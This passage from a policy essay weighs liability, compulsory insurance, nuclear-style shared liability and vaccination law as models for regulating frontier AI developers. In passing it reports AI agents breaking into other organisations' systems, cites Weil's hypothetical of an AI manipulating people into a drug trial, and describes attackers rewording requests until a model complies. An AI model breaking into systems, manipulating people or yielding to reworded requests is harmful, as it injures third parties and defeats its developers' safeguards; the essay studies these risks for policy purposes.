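None of these pauses shows what a developer would do if it had nothing to fear from legislators or investors. A company that expects regulation has a reason to look responsible while politicians are writing the rules. By August, a headline in TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) had paired OpenAI's slowdown with Bernie Sanders's threat of Senate action. The September pause also came amid pressure from lawmakers. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that several AI bills are circulating in Congress and that the Democrats, who want stronger safeguards, will take control in January.

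OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times, and it is unclear whether this made the company more or less careful. Investors would dislike another break-in just before a listing, so OpenAI had an extra reason to be careful. But they would also dislike a shelved product or other bad news, which gave the company a reason to keep launching models and say little about its failures. The share offering may help explain both the pauses and the slow email to Australia.

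The order of events at Anthropic fits the idea that pressure matters. The company weakened its promise in February, before any public break-ins, and paused training in the summer, after several. But by then it also had alarming new evidence about its own models, which would have given a conscientious company a reason to stop even without political pressure. The political threat is also easy to exaggerate. The White House opposed new restrictions throughout, and a company that trusted it to block them had little to gain from appearing cautious.

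The most convincing evidence of voluntary care would be a long, expensive pause over a danger known only to the developer, taken while its rivals pressed ahead and no legislature was threatening to act. The Astra slowdown and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra meet part of this description, since OpenAI acted on internal tests, but neither came at a politically quiet time. On 30 November the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both pointed to their voluntary pauses while calling for tighter rules (Grande, 2026), and neither claims that this restraint makes a law unnecessary.

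An opponent of mandates could accept that political pressure caused the pauses and argue that the threat of a law is therefore enough, but the threat can work only while companies believe it. Suppose a $20 million precaution would halve a 10 per cent chance of a break-in, and the developer thinks a break-in has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a law that costs it $1 billion. The precaution saves the developer an expected $25 million, which is more than it costs. If the developer decides that the chance of a law is only 20 per cent, the expected saving falls to $10 million and it skips the precaution. Congress would have to pass a law occasionally to keep the threat believable.

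## Whether liability and insurance can replace mandates

Even if Congress never passes a safety law, AI developers can be liable for harm they cause, which means they have a legal duty to pay for it after it happens. This liability comes from tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that American law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property, even if they have no contract with the victim. If a developer's researchers prompted a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escaped their test and damaged millions of machines, the developer might have to pay. Sacks and some other opponents of new mandates would rely on lawsuits over such harm.

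The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the better choice between liability and regulation depends on whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm it caused, whether it might never be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

### Knowledge and running costs

Developers usually know more than officials about what their models can do and what each safeguard would cost. Suppose a $40 million safeguard would halve the harm that any model does. One developer's model would do an expected $200 million of harm without it, and another's would do $20 million. If each developer had to pay for all the harm its model caused, the first would buy the safeguard and the second would not, and society would gain a net $60 million. A regulator who could not tell the two models apart would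 have to require the safeguard for both. The second developer would then spend $40 million to prevent $10 million of harm, and the net gain would fall to $30 million.

The state also needs less information to run a liability system. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, points out that the state does not have to estimate the harm in advance, because injurers pay for whatever harm occurs. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks this makes liability especially suitable for AI, since people disagree so much about the danger. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he argues that writing safety rules in advance requires some agreement about the risk, while liability increases automatically with the harm. For example, a court can award a hospital the cost of a break-in without deciding whether AI might cause human extinction.

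But liability does too little to restrain developers that underestimate the danger, and van der Merwe and colleagues warn that these developers may be the most eager to release models. Liability can also discourage a company from investigating dangers, because a memo describing one may later help a victim prove that the company was careless. A legal duty to test for specified dangers would prevent a company from protecting itself by not looking for them.

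Liability costs less to run than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts act only after someone is harmed, whereas a regulator has to check companies every year. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that leads to $20 billion in damages. If lawsuits cost one dollar per dollar of damages, the expected cost of litigation is $20 million a year, a tenth of the budget of a $200 million agency. Liability can cost more than regulation when accidents are frequent. If developers paid victims $500 million a year in small claims, the lawsuits would cost another $500 million, which is more than the agency's budget.

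### Companies that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. If a developer worth $800 billion causes a $5 trillion loss, it can pay at most 16 per cent of it, so liability deters the developer no more than if the loss were $800 billion.

The table shows how this affects the developer's incentive to take care. It assumes a safeguard that would cut the yearly chance of the loss from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. Two of the losses are estimates for real disasters that Friedman (2025) cites in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*.

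| Loss | Share the developer can pay | Yearly value of the safeguard to society | Yearly value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | 100% | $62.5 million | $62.5 million |
| $800 billion | 100% | $400 million | $400 million |
| $5 trillion | 16% | $2.5 billion | $400 million |
| $16 trillion (Covid-19 in the United States) | 5% | $8 billion | $400 million |

If the safeguard cost $1 billion a year, the developer would never buy it, although it would be well worth having against either of the two largest losses. The developer would also have no financial reason to limit the damage from a catastrophe that would bankrupt it anyway. Reducing the loss from $5 trillion to $1 trillion would save the developer nothing, even though it would save society an expected $4 billion a year.

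Even 16 per cent is optimistic, because an AI company's value depends largely on investors' hopes of future profits, which would shrink if the company caused a catastrophe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that a bankrupt company may struggle to sell assets such as its algorithms and brand, and that its staff can leave for competitors. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability because they consider an enormous award unfair, according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

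For smaller accidents, a developer's ability to pay matters much less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion liability would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. Its author, Cristian Trout, doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover an accident. He thinks the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence distort their decisions at least as much as a limited ability to pay does.

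### Harm that no one can trace to a developer

A developer may also escape payment because nobody sues it, or because the people who do cannot prove their case. Shavell describes a partial solution, which is to raise the damages in the cases that succeed:

damages = harm ÷ probability that the company has to pay

If victims can trace only a quarter of break-ins to the developer responsible, courts should award damages of four times the harm in each successful claim. This could work for small losses, but for a $500 billion loss the damages would have to be $2 trillion, which the developer, worth $800 billion, couldn't pay.

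Victims often cannot sue because they do not know what happened. Some of the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 noticed nothing until the developer told them. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never find out that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Even if they do, suing may cost more than they lost. Shavell points out that in such cases a company may skip a precaution that costs a hundredth as much as the harm, because it knows no one will sue.

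When a harm is spread across many people, statistics may show that a model caused it without showing who its victims were. Suppose 1,000 people a year in a city lose money to a certain kind of fraud, and the number rises to 1,300 because of a new model. The model caused 300 of the frauds, but the chance that it caused any particular one is only 23 per cent. Civil courts generally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so every victim could lose in court and the developer would pay nothing. If the number had risen to 2,500, the chance would be 60 per cent for each victim. The developer might then have to compensate all of them, including the 1,000 who would have lost money anyway.

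The criminal's involvement is a further obstacle. He is usually to blame but rarely has enough money to pay. Courts may decide that his crime relieves the developer of responsibility, especially if the developer could not have foreseen it. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts would consider misuse foreseeable, because developers themselves warn about it. But they note that American states have taken different approaches to gunmakers' liability for mass shootings, and a developer could face the same inconsistency. In 2005 Congress passed a law protecting gunmakers from liability for crimes committed with their products, as Weil recalls in *Your AI Breaks It?*

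Shavell's comparison therefore favours liability for accidents that are visible, traceable and small enough for the developer to pay for. The break-in at Hugging Face fit that description once OpenAI admitted responsibility, but an epidemic that a criminal started with a model's help would not. The 1983 working-paper version of Shavell's article concluded that the state should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment.

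### Negligence and strict liability

An injurer pays under negligence only if it took too little care, but under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Shavell shows that if courts never make mistakes and injurers can pay damages, both rules lead injurers to take the right precautions, though under negligence they may still do too much of a dangerous activity.

Suppose a deployment would earn a developer $100 million. Reasonable precautions would cost $30 million and leave an expected $90 million of harm to outsiders, so the deployment would make society $20 million worse off. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $20 million and would not deploy. Under a negligence rule, it would take the precautions, deploy, owe no damages and earn $70 million.

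Weil gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. A court would consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether he needed such a heavy vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, Weil expects courts to examine whether a developer used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a capable system. If the established techniques are inadequate, a developer could follow all of them, cause a disaster and owe nothing.

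He therefore wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they already do to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Van der Merwe and colleagues think existing law allows this but note that courts are reluctant to add activities to that category.

Strict liability could also stop useful deployments. Weil replies that it would discourage a system only when its expected damages approached its benefits, which is when society should want caution. That holds only if the developer collects most of the benefits, and Nordhaus found that most of the benefits of innovation in general go to other people.

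Negligence can also work better than strict liability when a company is judgment-proof. Suppose the safeguard in the table costs $500 million a year and the possible loss is $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the safeguard would reduce the $800 billion developer's expected payment from $800 million to $400 million a year, so the developer would save less than the safeguard costs. Under negligence, if courts regarded the safeguard as part of reasonable care, installing it would reduce the expected payment from $800 million to nothing, so the developer would buy it.

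Liability will lead a developer to adopt a particular safeguard only if the developer expects a court to require it. Developers have few, if any, court decisions about general-purpose models to guide them, and most tort cases settle before a judge can set a precedent. A regulation that specified the safeguard would remove the doubt, because courts treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence.

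### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter the worst disasters, because no one can sue after human extinction and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible. He proposes to make developers pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. In his example, a company tells an AI system to run a drug trial. The system struggles to find volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Weil thinks a court should award the victims compensation plus punitive damages for the catastrophe that a system that manipulates people might have caused.

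The punitive damages would have to be large enough to add up to the whole loss from a catastrophe:

punitive damages per near miss = loss from the catastrophe ÷ near misses per catastrophe

Under Weil's proposal, if there are 250 near misses for every $5 trillion catastrophe, each near miss should cost the developer $20 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about that amount. If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, each should cost $500 billion, which few developers could pay even once. Weil acknowledges that his proposal would work poorly if near misses were rare, and says society might then need a regulator to approve systems before release.

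A court applying this formula would also need to know how many near misses to expect before a catastrophe. If one expert told the jury 25 and another 2,500, the right award would be either $200 billion or $2 billion. Ordinary liability avoids such disagreements about extreme risks, but Weil's punitive damages would bring them into court.

Another obstacle is that the US Constitution limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. A developer whose near miss did $10 million of harm would therefore rarely owe more than about $90 million in punitive damages.

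Huge penalties for near misses would also give developers a strong reason to hide them. OpenAI might have told far fewer organisations about incidents involving its agents if each message could have led to a $20 billion claim. Weil's proposal would therefore work much better with a law requiring developers to report incidents.

### Making rivals share the cost

Friedman proposes a different solution for catastrophes too big for one company to pay for. Once the responsible developer had paid all it could, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, with the riskiest paying most. American insurers already have a similar arrangement, in which surviving companies help pay the claims of one that fails.

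Suppose five developers are each worth $800 billion, and one causes a $5 trillion loss. Together they could pay up to $4 trillion, so the victims could recover 80 per cent of their losses instead of 16. The safeguard in the table would be worth $2 billion a year to the five companies together. If it cost $1 billion, the other four would have good reason to press the fifth to install it, or even to help pay for it.

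The fifth developer would still gain only $400 million a year from the safeguard, so the scheme depends on its rivals' ability to monitor and influence it. They would need to know a lot about each other's safety work, and Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption to remove doubts about whether they could legally cooperate. He also suggests estimating each company's riskiness from factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. These reflect a company's size more than its care, so a developer that installed an excellent safeguard might owe just as much as before.

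The $4 trillion is also a maximum, because a disaster caused by one AI company would probably reduce the value of the others. If the victims could not prove the first developer liable, none of the five would have to pay. Friedman accepts that his scheme depends on effective liability law.

### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance can make a company less careful because the insurer pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Shavell explains that an insurer can avoid this problem if it can see how careful a customer is and adjust the premium accordingly. Otherwise, it will usually cover only part of the loss, so the customer still has some reason to take care.

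In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurers could make frontier developers safer, but only if the government intervened. He would require a few leading developers to insure themselves against specific catastrophes for perhaps $2 billion or more each. The policies could not exclude dangers such as biological weapons, and a developer could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insured only its parent. Ideally, the developers would jointly own a single specialised insurer, which would benefit from any safety research that reduced risk for all of them. If they refused, the government could make insurers form a pool to cover them.

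Ordinary insurers would probably not offer this cover voluntarily. After talking to people in the industry, Trout expects the supply to run out at not much more than $500 million, well short of $2 billion. A weaker law that required a wide range of AI companies to carry $100 million of cover, but allowed exclusions, would not solve the problem. Insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes and make little effort to prevent accidents.

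Insurers have sometimes judged rare dangers better than governments. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums of American nuclear insurers that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A later analysis of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. But insurers did not foresee the scale of the 11 September 2001 attacks or the business losses from prolonged Covid lockdowns, and they have almost no record of losses from frontier AI on which to base premiums.

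In 2025 more insurers were excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Brokers had expected existing policies to cover most small AI losses, such as those caused by a chatbot inventing facts, but Trout warned that this could change quickly if exclusions became common. Policies already exclude many of the worst disasters, including war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure.

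When an insurance policy excludes a risk, the developer is still liable for it but must pay any damages from its own funds. This gives a rich company more reason to be careful, but victims of a poor company receive less compensation. The insurer also has no reason to inspect the developer's safeguards against that risk.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power in the United States has operated under compulsory insurance and shared liability for decades. Electricity companies were largely unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The act requires operators to carry insurance, directs claims towards them and limits the total they pay. Insurers responded by forming a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers.

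The money comes in two layers, starting with $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, whoever caused the accident. Operators pay this in yearly instalments of about $25 million per reactor. With around 95 reactors taking part, the two layers provide a little over $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to help any remaining victims.

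The second layer closely resembles Friedman's proposal, and the insurance pool has several of the features Trout wants. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings agree reasonably well with those of the government's nuclear regulator.

But $16 billion would cover only about 0.3 per cent of a $5 trillion loss. Weil objects that such a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to make companies prevent catastrophes. A real accident can also cost far more than the cap. The Japanese government's estimates of the total cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, including dismantling the plant, have exceeded $100 billion.

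Price-Anderson did not replace regulation either. American nuclear plants need a federal licence, and government inspectors check them as well as insurers. Weil thinks that liability and regulation together have almost entirely stifled nuclear power, which he considers much safer than coal or gas. His complaint is a warning against copying the whole system for AI, but the example does not support the idea that insurance can make a dangerous industry safe without other rules.

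### Using both

Friedman's and Trout's proposals would also require new laws. A developer that had to buy $2 billion of insurance, or pay for a rival's disaster, would be under a mandate, even if the government left it free to choose its safeguards. Supporting either proposal is therefore consistent with distrusting officials' technical judgement, but not with objecting to the state compelling developers at all.

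Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither liability nor regulation is always better, because regulators lack information about individual companies and some injurers escape lawsuits or cannot pay. In the earlier example of two developers and a $40 million safeguard, full liability was better than a uniform rule. But if each developer expected to pay for only 30 per cent of the harm, installing the safeguard would reduce the riskier one's expected payments by only $30 million. Neither would buy it, and the uniform rule would be better by $30 million. Shavell concluded that using liability and regulation together is generally best.

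In 1990 the economists Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson explained another way liability and regulation can complement each other. Companies may not know how much care a court will demand under negligence law, so some take too little and others too much. A minimum legal standard can correct for too little care. But the standard should be lower than it would be if the state relied on regulation alone, because the fear of lawsuits will lead some companies to do more than the minimum.

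The state could use liability for most AI harms that victims can trace and developers can pay for, and require developers to keep records and report incidents so that victims can bring claims. It would have to rely more on required safeguards for catastrophes, where the fear of lawsuits is weakest. Weil would still make liability the main tool of AI governance. Van der Merwe and colleagues give it an "important, albeit subsidiary" role and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one.

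If the state uses both mandates and liability, it has to decide whether a developer that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes. A complete exemption would make costs more predictable and might encourage innovation. But a developer that discovered a danger the regulator had missed could then ignore it without paying for the harm. Courts usually treat obeying a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, not as proof, which leaves developers some reason to deal with such dangers.

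## What compulsory vaccination does and does not show

Lawsuits do little to stop an epidemic, because hardly anyone can prove who infected them. Many governments require vaccination instead. An AI safety mandate would resemble compulsory vaccination in one respect, because the state would make someone take a precaution largely to protect people who never agreed to the risk.

There are two arguments for compulsory vaccination. An unvaccinated person may infect others, including babies who are too young for the vaccine. And someone who refuses the vaccine but stays healthy because everyone else has had it free rides on them by benefiting without sharing the burden. These arguments are strongest in different situations, since a refuser can free ride only if other people are vaccinated, but he endangers hardly anyone once nearly everybody else is.

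### Herd immunity

Let R be the number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share v of the population is immune, and people mix evenly, one case infects only R × (1 − v) others. An outbreak dies out when that number is below 1, which happens when

share immune > 1 − 1/R

A population above this threshold has herd immunity, which protects even those who are not immune. *Measles Elimination Status* (Michaud, 2026) gives an R of 12 to 18 for measles. If R is 15, the threshold is about 93 per cent. Two doses of the vaccine are 97 per cent effective, so reaching the threshold by vaccination alone requires about 96 per cent coverage. Health authorities usually aim for at least 95 per cent.

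Herd immunity is a public good that does not require everyone to contribute. With an R of 15, meaning each infected person would infect 15 others if no one were immune, one person in 15 can lack immunity without the disease spreading.

### Why self-interest falls short

Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, used game theory to show why parents who consider only their own child may not produce herd immunity. Once enough other people are immune, even the slightest risk from the vaccine outweighs the risk of catching the disease.

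A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose the vaccine always works and the disease circulates permanently. Each case then infects one other person on average, so people who can still catch the disease make up 1/R of the population. The chance that an unvaccinated person eventually catches it is

1 − 1 ÷ (R × (1 − coverage))

With an R of 15, that chance is 67 per cent when coverage is 80 per cent, 33 per cent at 90 per cent coverage and 5 per cent at 93 per cent, and it falls to zero at the threshold. A parent who thinks the vaccine is half as harmful as the disease will therefore want it only while coverage is below 86.7 per cent. One who thinks it is a tenth as harmful will want it until coverage reaches 92.6 per cent.

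The true risk is much smaller. Giubilini (2019), in *An Argument for Compulsory Vaccination*, reports that measles kills about one in 5,000 people who catch it in rich countries, while fewer than one in a million vaccinated people have a severe allergic reaction. Even if that reaction were as bad as dying, coverage among well-informed parents would fall only about 0.03 percentage points short of the threshold. In this model, exaggerated fear of the vaccine causes a much larger shortfall than free riding alone. Michaud cites a 2025 poll in which almost 20 per cent of American adults thought it probably or definitely true that the measles vaccine is more dangerous than measles. Bauch and Earn also found that coverage is hard to restore after a scare, even when fear of the vaccine has greatly diminished.

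The theory can be too pessimistic about voluntary vaccination. Perisic and Bauch (2009) point out in *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* that the theory suggests eradication should be difficult or impossible without compulsion, yet smallpox has been eradicated. According to Giubilini, the United Kingdom reached 95 per cent coverage for the measles vaccine in 2017 without coercion.

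### Jacobson v. Massachusetts

In February 1902 smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's board of health ordered all inhabitants who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897 to get vaccinated, free of charge. State law allowed boards to do this when they thought it necessary, and set a five-dollar fine for adults who refused.

Henning Jacobson refused to be vaccinated, saying that a childhood vaccination had caused him great suffering for a long time and that his son had reacted badly too. He offered to prove that vaccination was dangerous, but the trial court would not hear the evidence, and the jury convicted him.

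The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Jacobson v. Commonwealth of Massachusetts* (1905), with two justices dissenting. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a community has "the right to protect itself against an epidemic of disease". Some doctors denied that vaccination worked, but Harlan thought the legislature, not a court or jury, should choose between the rival medical theories.

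Legal scholars later drew four limits from his opinion:

- **Necessity.** The board could act only when it thought public health or safety required it, and smallpox was already spreading.
- **Reasonable means.** A court should strike down a health law that has "no real or substantial relation" to public health.
- **Proportionality.** Courts may step in if officials go far beyond what public safety reasonably requires.
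- **Avoidance of harm.** The state should not vaccinate an adult whose health makes it dangerous. Harlan called that "cruel and inhuman in the last degree", but Jacobson had not shown that he was unfit for the vaccine in 1902.

The decision shows that an American state may compel people before all the experts agree. It gives weaker support to AI mandates against dangers that have not yet appeared, because Cambridge had an epidemic and doctors had almost a century of experience with the vaccine. A closer legal parallel would be the requirement, which Harlan mentioned many states had, that children be vaccinated before starting school, since it applies even when there is no outbreak. Harlan was deciding only whether the Constitution allowed the law, not whether it was wise. Jacobson's lawyers told the court that 34 states had no compulsory vaccination law and suffered no more from smallpox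 than the rest.

### The moral dispute

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan compares refusing a vaccine to firing a gun into the air. In *A defense of compulsory vaccination* (2014), she argues that nobody is entitled to impose deadly risks on innocent bystanders, so the state may forbid both.

Giubilini also supports compulsion, but he thinks this comparison works well only where vaccination rates are low. Where herd immunity exists, he says, going unvaccinated is more like shooting among people who wear good bulletproof jackets. Flanigan says tiny effects can add up to serious harm, as in overfishing. Giubilini replies that this shows only that refusers do harm together, not that any one of them does.

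He therefore also argues from fairness, comparing vaccine refusal to tax evasion. One person's unpaid tax makes no noticeable difference to a country, but the law still makes everyone pay. He thinks people have a duty to contribute when the burden on each is small, the contributions together protect the community, and the burden ought to be shared fairly. With a law, each person can also be confident that others will do their part.

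The best objection to compulsory vaccination is that the state should use the least coercive policy that works. If a country has already reached herd immunity through persuasion, punishing the last few refusers makes the system fairer but hardly makes anyone safer. Giubilini answers that the law doesn't excuse a few tax evaders because the government can function without their money. But putting a vaccine into someone's body is a more serious intrusion than taking their money, so fairness has more to outweigh.

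Libertarians disagree about compulsory vaccination. In *A Libertarian Case for Mandatory Vaccinations*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that the state may compel people to accept certain vaccines because refusers wrongfully impose undue harm, not because everyone owes something to the common good. A post on a BMJ blog objects that Brennan's test of whether a risk is unacceptable depends on its effect on welfare, although libertarians reject restricting liberty to increase welfare. The post also disputes his claim that the state may regulate people because of a risk they impose only collectively. Bernstein (2017), in *The Implications of Libertarianism for Compulsory Vaccination*, concludes that libertarians must either find new arguments for compulsion or oppose it.

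Flanigan suspects some libertarians resist compulsion because officials tend to exceed their authority. She thinks they confuse whether compulsion is right in principle with how well a government would carry it out. Someone deciding how to vote on a law has to consider both.

### American mandates in 2026

Every American state requires vaccines for school, according to Vaccinate Your Family's *National Kindergarten Vaccination Coverage Rate Data Continues to Show Declines in Protection* (2026). All allow medical exemptions, and most also allow religious or philosophical ones. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026) reports that 4.2 per cent of kindergartners had an exemption from at least one vaccine in the 2025–26 school year, up from 3.6 per cent a year earlier.

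Measles vaccination coverage was 92.4 per cent, down from 95.2 per cent in 2019–20, and ranged from 75.2 per cent in Idaho to 98.9 per cent in West Virginia. Suppose R is 15, people mix evenly and nobody is immune from a past infection. Each case would then infect about four others in a town with Idaho's coverage and 1.6 in a town with the national figure. With West Virginia's coverage, each case would infect only 0.6 others, so the outbreak would die out.

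On 17 November the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the measles elimination status the United States had held since 2000. The Rio Times' *US and Mexico Lose Measles-Free Status* (2026) explains that the same strain had been spreading in the country for at least 12 months. The CDC had confirmed 5,412 cases in 2026 by 12 November, and states had reported ten deaths, according to The Korea Times' *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* (2026).

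Exemptions explain only some of the missing vaccination records. About 280,000 kindergartners had no record of completing their measles vaccination, but only 155,000 were exempt from one or more vaccines. At least 125,000 were therefore in school with neither a complete record nor an exemption, although some may have been vaccinated and lacked the paperwork. An AI mandate could fail in the same way if regulators never checked whether companies had done the required tests.

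Stricter enforcement can help. During an outbreak in 2018 and 2019, officials in New York made vaccination compulsory in affected areas, fined parents who refused and kept unvaccinated children out of school. Health workers gave 60,000 doses in a few months, and the outbreak ended in under a year. The officials also ran a large information campaign, so it is unclear how much the compulsion contributed. Michaud found little evidence that the states with the worst outbreaks in 2025 had taken similar measures, but he also blames cuts in public health funding and mixed messages from federal officials.

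### One developer can be enough

In a city of 100,000 people, one more unvaccinated person lowers the vaccination rate by a thousandth of a percentage point. But only a few companies build frontier AI models, and one of them might cause a catastrophe on its own. If nine developers out of ten contain their agents, the tenth developer's agents can still break into a hospital's computers, so the other nine do not create anything like herd immunity.

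Flanigan's gunfire analogy therefore fits a careless developer better than a vaccine refuser in a well-protected town, because other developers' safeguards do not protect the public from the careless one. The second objection to Brennan is also weaker here, since one developer may impose an unacceptable risk alone. The first objection remains, because deciding which risks are unacceptable still involves weighing them against the benefits of AI.

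The possibility that the danger isn't real is a good objection to strict measures against an AI-assisted epidemic, but a poor objection to rules on containing agents, because agents have already broken into other people's systems.

The public can also get protection from sources other than the developer, such as software patches. A patched computer cannot catch or spread a worm that relies on the old flaw. If each infected machine would infect five others, patching 80 per cent of machines would stop the worm from spreading, according to the threshold formula. Patching is closer to vaccination than a developer's safeguards are, and the free-rider argument applies to companies that leave their own software unpatched. Widespread patching would weaken the case for restricting a developer, just as herd immunity weakens the harm argument against a person who refuses vaccination, but it would not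 protect anyone from an AI agent that found a new flaw.

The penalty has to be different too. Cambridge could let Jacobson pay five dollars and stay unvaccinated, as long as few others did the same. But the law would fail if a frontier developer could pay a fine and continue a deployment that might cause a catastrophe, so a regulator needs the power to stop such a deployment.

### What a careless developer takes from the others

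The free-rider argument applies less well to AI developers. Someone who refuses a vaccine is safer because other people are vaccinated, but rivals' safeguards do not make a developer's own agents safer. A developer that skips safeguards gains instead by launching sooner and taking its rivals' customers.

A careless developer might still free ride on the industry's reputation, because it will find customers more easily if careful developers persuade the public to trust AI. But that trust mainly benefits the industry, and the state has little reason to make companies protect each other's sales.

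The fairness argument works better for sharing information about accidents. If five developers publish reports of what went wrong and a sixth reads them all but publishes nothing, the sixth is like Giubilini's tax evader. Publishing a report is a small burden, and the reports together make everyone safer, so this case meets his conditions for a duty to contribute. A long pause in development would be a much larger burden, and fairness alone would be a weak reason to require it.

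Foreign competition weakens the fairness argument further. Giubilini accepts that a duty of fairness loses much of its force if too many other people fail to contribute, and an American law cannot guarantee that an American developer's Chinese rivals will contribute. The harm argument is less vulnerable to this, because a man who fires a gun into the air is not excused by the fact that someone across the river is doing the same. A developer has a better excuse if holding back would not reduce anyone's danger, for example because an equally dangerous model is already free to download.

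### Vaccines and AI safeguards

The measles vaccine has been in use in the United States since 1963, and researchers know how well it works and how often it causes harm. AI safeguards are much newer, and the models they are supposed to control change every few months.

Vaccines and AI safeguards are less alike than their published success rates can make them look. Two doses of the vaccine are 97 per cent effective, and in OpenAI's tests its Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests. But unlike a virus, which cannot search for the people whose vaccine failed, an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

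Nobody can observe whether a safeguard prevents a rare AI catastrophe as directly as doctors could see whether vaccinated people caught smallpox when it came to their town. This makes it harder to argue that a particular AI safeguard is a reasonable means of preventing harm. The objection has less force against a duty to test, because testing itself produces evidence. Governments have sometimes compelled people to use a fairly new safeguard. Bavaria made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1807, only nine years after Edward Jenner published his account of it, but doctors could already see how vaccinated people fared in outbreaks.

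### Bodies and budgets

Jacobson called compulsory vaccination an assault on his person. Requiring a company to test its AI model takes money and time but doesn't intrude on anyone's body, so in this respect an AI mandate needs less justification than a vaccine mandate.

However, AI safeguards can take considerable money and time, and people outside the company may bear some of the burden. A vaccination takes a few minutes, but a safeguard might cost hundreds of millions of dollars or delay a useful medical system. A lone programmer who wants to publish a model would also lose some personal freedom. The limits of necessity and proportionality should therefore still apply to AI mandates.

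Giubilini thinks the few people injured by a vaccine deserve compensation, and several countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, have funds for this. These people are injured so that others can be safer, whereas a developer that has to pay for a safeguard is more like the factory owner whose neighbours, Nozick thought, owed him nothing.

### Quarantine

Harlan used another example that fits AI better. An American arrives in port on a ship that has had cases of yellow fever or cholera. He seems healthy, but in some circumstances the authorities may hold him on the ship or in a quarantine station until a careful inspection shows that the danger of spreading the disease has passed.

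Quarantine controls one possible source of harm, so the case for it does not depend on how many other people have taken precautions. Illness among the other passengers also gives a particular reason for suspicion. A regulator could similarly hold back a model after tests or incidents revealed a serious danger, without treating every model as suspect. OpenAI did something like this voluntarily when it paused work on its most capable models in September, but it decided for itself when to resume, whereas a ship's captain does not decide when a quarantine ends.

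Quarantine has to begin early, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, just as a port cannot recall infected passengers who have scattered across the country. Quarantining the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have meant cutting them off from the internet during testing.

The best objection to this comparison is that quarantine has a natural end. Cholera symptoms usually appear within five days of infection, so officials know roughly how long to wait. There is no set period within which an AI model's dangers would appear, so a regulator who waited for proof of safety might never allow its release.

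An AI quarantine would therefore need a time limit and a published list of tests that the system could pass to end it. Passing them would show only that the inspectors had not found the dangers they looked for. The developer should also be able to challenge the quarantine in court, since Harlan thought judges should still be able to intervene when health officials used their powers arbitrarily.

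## What pollution, finance, aviation and hazardous research show

Port officials could end a cholera quarantine after a few days because doctors knew how the disease behaved. Regulators of dangerous industries have had varying amounts of such knowledge. Four questions help identify which of these industries AI most resembles: whether anyone can measure the harm before a disaster, whether a tested safeguard exists, whether investigators can identify the source, and how many people or companies must comply.

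### Air pollution

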